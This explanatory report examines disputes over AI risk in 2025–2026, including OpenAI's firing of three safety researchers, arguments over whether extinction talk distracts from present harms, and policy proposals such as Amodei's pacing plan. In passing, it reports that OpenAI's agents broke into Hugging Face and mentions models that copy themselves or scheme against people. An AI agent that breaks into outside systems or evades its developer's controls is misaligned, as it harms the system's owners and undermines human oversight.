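The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers have given different accounts of why.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

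Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

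Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a rule about confidential information because he puts safety first. Much depends on what the researchers shared, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, wrote in a post quoted by 凤凰网 that he didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic and potentially damaging step.

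In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three researchers also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. If they are right, public statements will become a less reliable guide to what OpenAI's employees think. If few employees sign a letter, they might be less worried than others, or only more afraid of losing their jobs.

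### Bengio's appeal to leave

Bengio published his letter on the same day the dismissed researchers published theirs. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work," and urged those who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies.

He concedes there are good reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must reach self-improving AI before China or a less responsible rival does, because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build it safely.

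His appeal depends on what would happen after a careful researcher left. If the company found an equally able replacement who worried less, its models might become more dangerous. If good safety researchers are scarce, their departure might slow the company down, or at least stop it from using their reputations to reassure the public. The effect probably varies by job. Coxon had helped to make models more capable, so his departure did not shrink the safety teams. Korbak was one of the people who could explain OpenAI's failures to an outside investigator, and METR's work would be harder if everyone like him left.

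Paul Christiano, by contrast, fears an AI takeover but joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the committee that has the final say on safety decisions.

Bengio also has something to gain. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people, and he also used his letter to recruit for it and similar groups. LawZero has no shareholders, but it needs talented people, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

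### How to tell the explanations apart

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but self-interest and conscience should usually lead to different behavior. Someone who is willing to lose money to give a warning probably believes it. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, and Mills reports that his equity would have begun to vest, or become his to keep, after six. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I'm just stuck'* that Andrew Ho, who worked at OpenAI for eight months, holds about $700,000 of its equity. At the same rate, Coxon would have earned roughly $525,000 in six months. Anthropic's terms may have been quite different, but he probably gave up a lot of money.

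That makes it hard to believe that Coxon was advertising Anthropic. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns equity in OpenAI, though, which could become more valuable if people believe AI is extraordinarily powerful. His post also got more than 115 million views, and most people value attention. But neither benefit seems a likely reason to leave the industry two months before a large payment.

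The chief executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 gave up almost nothing by signing, because the statement did not require them to change their plans. Their signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation. This doesn't show that they were insincere, since people often say true things when they have nothing to lose.

The rule someone proposes can also be evidence of their motives, especially if it would bind their own company. Musk's support for the 2023 pause is weak evidence of sincerity, since his new company was nowhere near the limit. Amodei's 2026 plan is stronger evidence, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models and includes a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That wait would hold back the leading companies most, so it is hard to see how it would protect them from startups. The audits and assessments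 fit Sacks's charge better, because a rule can bind a large company and still benefit it by hurting smaller rivals more.

In September, Sacks raised the simpler objection that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A company that stops alone may lose its market, but it can still take smaller steps. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. That delay is short, but it is longer than a company would need if it only wanted publicity.

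Many academics with nothing to sell also warn about losing control of AI. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an open letter that also asked for AI security breaches to be made public, which no company would want. In his speech at the UN Security Council on September 23, Bengio said that AI companies admit the risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions." He later wrote that Altman and Amodei had given very similar speeches there. Since their critics are just as alarmed, the companies can't have invented this fear for publicity.

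In interviews by Severin Field and his colleagues, academics were more doubtful than company researchers that AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed. The company researchers may believe it because they have seen unreleased models or because it makes their own work seem more important, but the interviews don't show which.

Few people who warn about AI are completely independent, even those who work outside AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding, as much as $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. An outside group that criticizes AI companies could therefore still benefit if those companies' shares did well.

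### Why a bad motive does not refute an argument

A person's interest in making a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Even if Musk wanted a pause so that he could catch up, that wouldn't show that GPT-4's successors were safe. Anyone who rejects the pause letter still has to find something wrong with its reasons.

A speaker's motive matters when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous, and the company then warns that it is. The company would give this warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous. If it would also warn about a safe model 80% of the time, because warnings are good publicity, the warning should raise the estimate only to about 22%. If it would warn about a safe model 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 43%. A self-interested warning is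 weaker evidence of danger, but it never becomes evidence that the model is safe.

Outside investigators are valuable because if METR can examine what happened at Hugging Face, nobody has to decide how far to trust OpenAI's account of it. The researchers' fear that employees will stop talking to outsiders is therefore serious, whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the researchers.

Sacks should be judged the same way. He is an investor, and strict rules could hurt the kind of companies that investors like him back. But readers can check his argument about fixed costs without trusting him, because anyone can estimate what an audit would cost a small company.

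## Whether the two kinds of concern compete

Critics of the 2023 pause letter complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. This complaint combines three claims: that such talk uses up public attention, draws money and researchers away from present harms, and keeps legislators from passing laws against them. Experiments on the public count against the claim about attention. The evidence about research is indirect, and the evidence about law is little more than a list of bills.

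### The objections of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter cited the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which had warned about the harms of ever larger language models. Within days, the paper's four listed authors publicly rejected the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) named three present harms that it said the letter did not address: exploited workers and "massive data theft," an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

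They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds," because people who think an AI system acts by itself may blame the system for harm when the company that built it is responsible. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model architectures and to answer for what their products generate. And they wanted the people most affected, such as content moderators and artists, to have a say in these decisions.

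Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of these harms. It included a question about machine-made propaganda and an objection to "unelected tech leaders," and they supported its call for watermarking. But they were right that it left out the people who filter and label data for AI companies and the artists whose work trains the models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

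Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed with the letter that misinformation, the impact on work, and safety were among the main risks of AI. But in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they argued that the letter focused on a speculative version of each.

| The letter's worry | The harm they thought more real | Their example |
|---|---|---|
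| A flood of propaganda | People relying on false output | The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool |
| The loss of all jobs | Companies gaining power over workers | People who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
| Loss of control of civilization | Security flaws in existing products | Hackers could make an AI assistant reveal personal data |

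A pause on new models would not fix any of the harms in the middle column. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred product safety and consumer protection rules, which can differ between, say, a search engine and a medical tool.

In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term worries "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. His criticism is partly about commercial motives, but talk of extinction could distract from those harms even if everyone involved were sincere.

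### Public attention

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

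Each experiment had four main groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

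Participants then rated different outcomes. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it, and the second asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how much impact it would have. The third study repeated all these questions. This table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings:

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Third study |
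|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only one of the six numbers is negative, a drop of 0.42, and the third study did not reproduce it. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third study's reported p-value implies that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction, so reading about extinction may even have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

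All four groups, including the participants who had read five headlines about extinction, also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. But the two concerns could still compete for other limited resources, such as news coverage. An editor who gives the front page to extinction can't also give it to wrongful arrests. The effects also come from a single short reading, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. And the participants were members of the public, not the people who award research grants or write laws.

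*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown while interest in existential risk rose. But ChatGPT may have increased interest in everything about AI, so the analysis can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

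### Research and funding

Funding for one kind of research crowds out another only if the other gets less money than it otherwise would have. Suppose ethics research gets $50 million a year and safety research gets $10 million, and a donor who cares only about extinction gives safety research another $90 million. The share going to ethics research falls from 83% to 33%, but it still gets $50 million.

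Some of the money behind AI safety came from donors of this kind. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund in 2022, before his company went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field grew and describes it as an "epistemic community," a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper covers four of the community's activities, which are web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People who enter the community through these activities then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and bring its ideas with them.

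Researchers' time is harder to expand than their budgets. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed said some Future Fund grants released computer science professors from teaching so they could do this research. Some of the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. In the same interview, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said nonprofits with similar ideas spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other worldviews that displaced.

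These examples show how crowding out could happen. Whether it did depends on whether the same professors and fellows would otherwise have worked on ethics or on something unrelated, such as chip design.

Published papers give little sign that ethics has been pushed aside. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and classed 2,959 as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and 609 as mixed. The ethics and safety counts are close partly because two of the 12 conferences are mainly about ethics.

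Roytburg and Miller focused more on collaboration. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and they call the divide structural. But they classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, so the divide seems sharpest among people who work on only one side of it. Separation also doesn't show that the two fields compete, because both can grow even if their researchers ignore each other.

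Much of what researchers call AI safety is not about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023, and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabeled or unusual data that causes an image classifier to fail. The least common was "undesirable behavior," which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

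That result depends heavily on the search terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align," which would bring in engineers who may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss existential risk at length. Some of the work they counted also does not address the critics' concerns. Making an image classifier more robust, for example, does not help an underpaid content moderator. The review shows that safety research is not only about extinction, but the subjects that matter most to the critics could still have lost out.

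A later comparison by the same two researchers fits the crowding-out claim less well. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields has grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved toward ethics. If fear of extinction were drawing ethics researchers away from their subject, one would expect ethics papers to move toward safety instead. Some of the change may come from AI writing tools, which make abstracts sound similar.

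### Law

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for them, which helps technology companies and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*). Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

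Legislators' actions since then do not fit this well. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can check these examples.

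Later events suggest the same thing. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots. Congress also passed its law on intimate deepfakes that year but had still passed nothing on superintelligence.

But a list of laws can't show which others would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. A better test would compare how much time legislative committees spent on bias or surveillance before and after the spring of 2023. Researchers could also brief randomly chosen legislators' offices about extinction and see whether those offices changed their plans for other AI bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, accepts that the Zurich experiments weigh against simple distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, political agendas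 and regulation as open questions.

Both concerns may lose out more to support for AI innovation and companies than to each other. When a group of US senators released an AI policy plan in May 2024, most headlines were about its focus on innovation. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the safety community's influence in one section, on safeguarding against AI risks. Newsom's reasons for his 2024 veto included the burden on California's AI companies.

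The two concerns can still conflict over particular measures. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that fear of catastrophe would lead developers to restrict access to their models, making it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. More public attention or funding would not resolve that conflict, because someone would still have to decide who may examine a model.

### Causes in common

People who disagree about which kind of harm matters most can still want to change the conditions that make both more likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, questions the need to choose between short-term and long-term risks and criticizes the editorial for overlooking how they are connected.

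One such condition is that developers don't understand their own models. Almost every signer the MIT students interviewed complained about this, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) list it among seven problems that both literatures study. Ethics researchers want explanations that would let someone refused a loan, for example, find out why and challenge the decision. Safety researchers want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. A method that reliably showed why a model gave a particular answer would help with both.

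Haste contributes to both near-term and existential risks. A company that releases a model after a week of testing could easily miss a bias against some applicants and a tendency to deceive users.

Both camps also worry about concentrated power. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the day the extinction statement came out, argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. This was an objection to the statement, but many people who fear superintelligence also object to a few companies deciding whether to build it.

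The same event can support both concerns. Amodei treated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning about losing control of AI. It was also a security failure in an existing system, the kind of problem Kapoor and Narayanan wanted people to worry about in 2023. Gebru and colleagues could argue that OpenAI, rather than its agents, should be held responsible for the damage.

### Smaller harms that add up

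Present harms might also become an existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, looked for ways existing AI could increase dangers from other sources. For example, AI-generated falsehoods could make a pandemic deadlier by persuading people to refuse a vaccine.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover destroys or disempowers humanity, from *accumulative* risk, in which many lesser harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilization, and violations of rights. In it, each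 harm weakens the institutions that would normally contain the others, until a crisis that a healthier society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

The connections between the harms matter more than the size of any one of them. Suppose a country's news media, economy and computer networks each fail one year in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three happen in the same year about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the economy has an even chance of failing in any year the media fail, and the networks have an even chance of failing in any year both do. All three then fail together about once in 40 years, even though each still fails only one year in ten.

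Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. In her scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without much resistance, whereas real people notice that their lives are getting worse and organize against it. The open letters since 2023 are evidence for this objection. But some harms on Kasirzadeh's list would weaken resistance. Surveillance makes organizing dangerous, and people who don't trust any source of news may not agree on what to resist. The likelihood of her scenario depends largely on whether people react before those harms are far advanced.

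If Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on surveillance or misinformation. That person might still spend the next dollar on preventing an AI takeover, and would have little reason to care about harms that stay small, however cruel they are to the people who suffer them. The two camps would therefore share some projects but could still have different priorities.

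### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI could cooperate on policy without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people accept a particular rule for different reasons. One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species, which some people support because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because an obscure plant might turn out to contain a medicine.

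In the 2023 dispute over the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues rejected most of the letter's reasoning but supported its demand for systems that distinguish real media from synthetic media. The 2024 deepfake letter explicitly allowed people to sign without sharing all of its reasons.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is a larger example. Its website describes it as a declaration for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence" and displays the logos of 42 endorsing organizations. They include groups that seldom work together, and "keeping humans in charge" can mean something different to each of them. The last column of this table is inferred from what the organizations mostly work on.

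| Kind of organization | Examples among the endorsers | What "humans in charge" probably means to them |
|---|---|---|
| Groups worried about superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI, Evitable | People don't lose control to AI |
| Labor unions | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | Employers don't replace workers or copy performers without their consent |
| Family and children's groups | Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Technology companies don't shape children's lives |
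| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Machines don't take over what gives human life its dignity |
| Democracy and consumer groups | Common Cause, Public Citizen, Protect Democracy | Voters, not companies or officials with new powers, make the decisions |

Unlike the pause letter, which individuals signed, the declaration has the support of organizations with members, staff and experience lobbying on their own issues. This makes it more useful for passing laws but weaker evidence of AI researchers' views, since most of the endorsing groups represent other people.

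The vagueness that allows such a coalition may also limit it. A teachers' union and PauseAI can both want humans in charge, but they might disagree about a bill that protected teachers' jobs and did not restrict the training of frontier models. In their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about groups that share a platform and avoid discussing their disagreements, because each can then use the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does. They recommend stating the disagreements openly and working together on specific problems.

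The coalition also lacks some of the people who started the argument. Neither the AI Now Institute nor DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, is among the 42 organizations shown. Many critics of the pause letter worked on the same issues as the unions and consumer groups that endorsed the declaration, so their absence may be due more to distrust of the Future of Life Institute than to disagreement over policy.

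### What still divides the camps

The deepest disagreement is about whether superintelligence is realistic. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible. He dismisses the idea that AI models will program much better versions of themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. That dismissal is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, although writing code is still far from running the research without people. Newport still thinks the pursuit of superintelligence can do damage, so he and the people who fear superintelligence both oppose that pursuit.

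Some critics are more moderate. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence. It thinks attention to superintelligence makes it harder to govern the highly capable models that already exist. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic risks and others. People with such views can support limits on frontier models, but they would want the same laws to address ordinary harms.

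The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that regulation should rest on science that investigates real harms, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing. This standard is reasonable for harms that happen often, because researchers can count the victims and test remedies, but it would exclude any danger that could happen only once. People who fear extinction therefore have to rely on theory, forecasts and smaller incidents, which their critics often regard as speculation.

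Gebru's complaint about language has also lasted. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that treating AI systems like people can lead institutions to overstate the systems' independence and obscure the human decisions behind them. This objection can still apply even if AI agents are becoming independent, because the people who trained the agents, gave them internet access and chose when to stop them can still be responsible for what they do.

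Both camps have trouble reaching non-experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk issued its warnings before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues wanted moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say. In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* accepted signatures only from employees of frontier AI companies.

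## How the motives shape the policies proposed

A law on AI can apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, or when somebody uses it. People who worry about deepfakes, privacy or jobs mostly want rules on use, while those who fear catastrophe mostly want rules on training and release. Even people with the same worry often disagree about how strict the rules should be.

This table matches each worry to some of the laws, bills and proposals that address it.

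| Harm feared | Measure | Stage | Who bears the duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US law) | Use | Platforms that host users' posts | A request from the person shown |
| Deceptive media | EU AI Act, labeling rules (law) | Release and use | Developers of generators, and organizations that publish deepfakes | Generating or publishing synthetic content |
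| Voice-clone fraud | Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (US bill) | Use | Callers and senders of texts | Intent to defraud, or AI that imitates a human |
| Loss of privacy | General Data Protection Regulation (EU law) | Training and use | Whoever decides how to use the data | Handling data about identifiable people |
| Job loss | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (US bill) | Use | Large employers | Layoffs and other job changes due to AI |
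| Job loss | Robot tax (US proposal) | Use | Employers | Replacing workers with machines |
| Misuse or loss of control | SB 53 (California law) | Training and release | Frontier developers | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Misuse or loss of control | MONITOR Act (US bill) | Release | Developers of advanced models | A plan to release a model |
| Runaway self-improvement | SAFE AI Act (US draft bill) | Training | Frontier developers | A requirement set by the regulator |
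| Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Training and release | Everyone | A system that matches people across many tasks |

Most of the policies in the upper rows impose a duty when something happens to a person, such as a fake image, a phone call or a layoff. The duties in the lower rows depend on the model's size or abilities, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

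### Rules on deepfakes, privacy and jobs

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. This helps victims who find the image, but the platform's duty begins only after someone has made and posted it. The 2024 deepfake letter also called for liability for the companies that supply the software, which the Act does not impose.

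Labeling rules are meant to keep people from being fooled. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one bill that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Another, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, would ban the use of AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and would require disclosure when a call or text uses AI to imitate a human. Neither had moved beyond introduction by February 2026. A government press office would probably obey a disclosure rule. A criminal who uses a synthetic voice to fake a kidnapping won't, so against fraud the rule would mostly give prosecutors another charge to bring.

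Researchers who want AI developers to get people's permission before using their data are asking for more than Europe's main privacy law requires. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, anyone who handles data about identifiable people needs a legal basis, but consent is only one of six. Meta, for example, relies on its "legitimate interests" when it trains models on Europeans' public posts, so people can object but the company doesn't have to ask them first.

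Most policies on jobs are still proposals. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report the layoffs they attribute to AI. The reports would give economists some of the data they want, though a company could still blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a robot tax on companies that replace workers with machines. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on software, so replacing a worker who earns $60,000 with a system that costs the same saves $4,590 a year in tax. A robot tax could remove that advantage, but the government would have to decide which workers each system had replaced. That would be difficult when a company doubles its output without hiring anyone, because it has not replaced any particular worker.

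### The European law that serves both concerns

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when most worries about AI concerned particular uses. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European Union "scrambled" in 2023 to rework the proposal to cover generative models. The resulting law has two layers, one for particular uses and one for generative models.

One layer regulates how AI is used. For example, it bans scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases and using emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows AI in hiring and credit scoring but treats these uses as high-risk and requires measures such as human oversight and data quality checks.

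The other layer regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk," its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about four weeks. Training voice-cloning software takes far less computing power than either threshold, so these rules do almost nothing about deepfakes.

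The Act's preamble lists systemic risks that include disinformation and harm to privacy, as well as chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A company that tests a large model under this law therefore has to consider both near-term and existential concerns.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the law let the European Commission begin fining developers a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose postponing those on the most capable models. Critics of extinction talk had feared that action on present harms would be delayed in this way, although the Commission's stated reasons were unfinished technical standards and costs to business.

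### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down because he fears self-improvement and misaligned agents. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, each of which needs more parties to agree than the one before:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
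2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

The steps can overlap, but the later ones depend on the first. If outsiders can't check what a company is doing, its rivals have little reason to trust its promise to train more slowly.

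Anthropic was also showing legislators a much milder draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

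These numbers are far below the million deaths or $100 billion that specialists in Saeri's Delphi study counted as catastrophic. The restriction to three causes matters more. Under this draft, a model could not be blocked for causing mass unemployment, or for voice-clone fraud that cost families $2 billion, twice the threshold. The word "imminent" also makes the power hard to use against a model that might become dangerous months later, after helping to build its successor.

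In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's draft bill seemed to put business interests ahead of safety, and that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic replied that the bill contained policies it had been advocating since June. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the draft may have lagged behind Amodei's thinking. A company that wants a bill to pass may also ask for less than it believes is necessary.

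On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with principles for federal law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists five:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they start to train it or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also have to test it.
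- **Embedded evaluators.** The step Anthropic had taken voluntarily would become law.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing.** The government could stop a company from training or deploying models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

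Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public," through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. That standard is broader than the October draft's list of imminent dangers. The October draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei argues in the November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei's main fears hardly changed between September and November, yet in that time he and his company backed both a fairly weak bill and a fairly strong set of principles.

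### Lifland's objection

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has much the same fears as Amodei and supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He likes the waiting period too, but estimates that it would gain little time.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
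| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median forecasts from his group's model, with large uncertainty. They are also generous, because the estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

A required wait before using a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, and a company has to wait 75 days before using it. In those 75 days, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done in 50 days with the new one, so it loses only 25 days. If the same thing happened with three successive models, it would lose 75 days in total. If each new model instead made research twice as fast as the last, the company would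 lose 37.5 days per wait, so the waiting period has more effect as AI contributes more to research.

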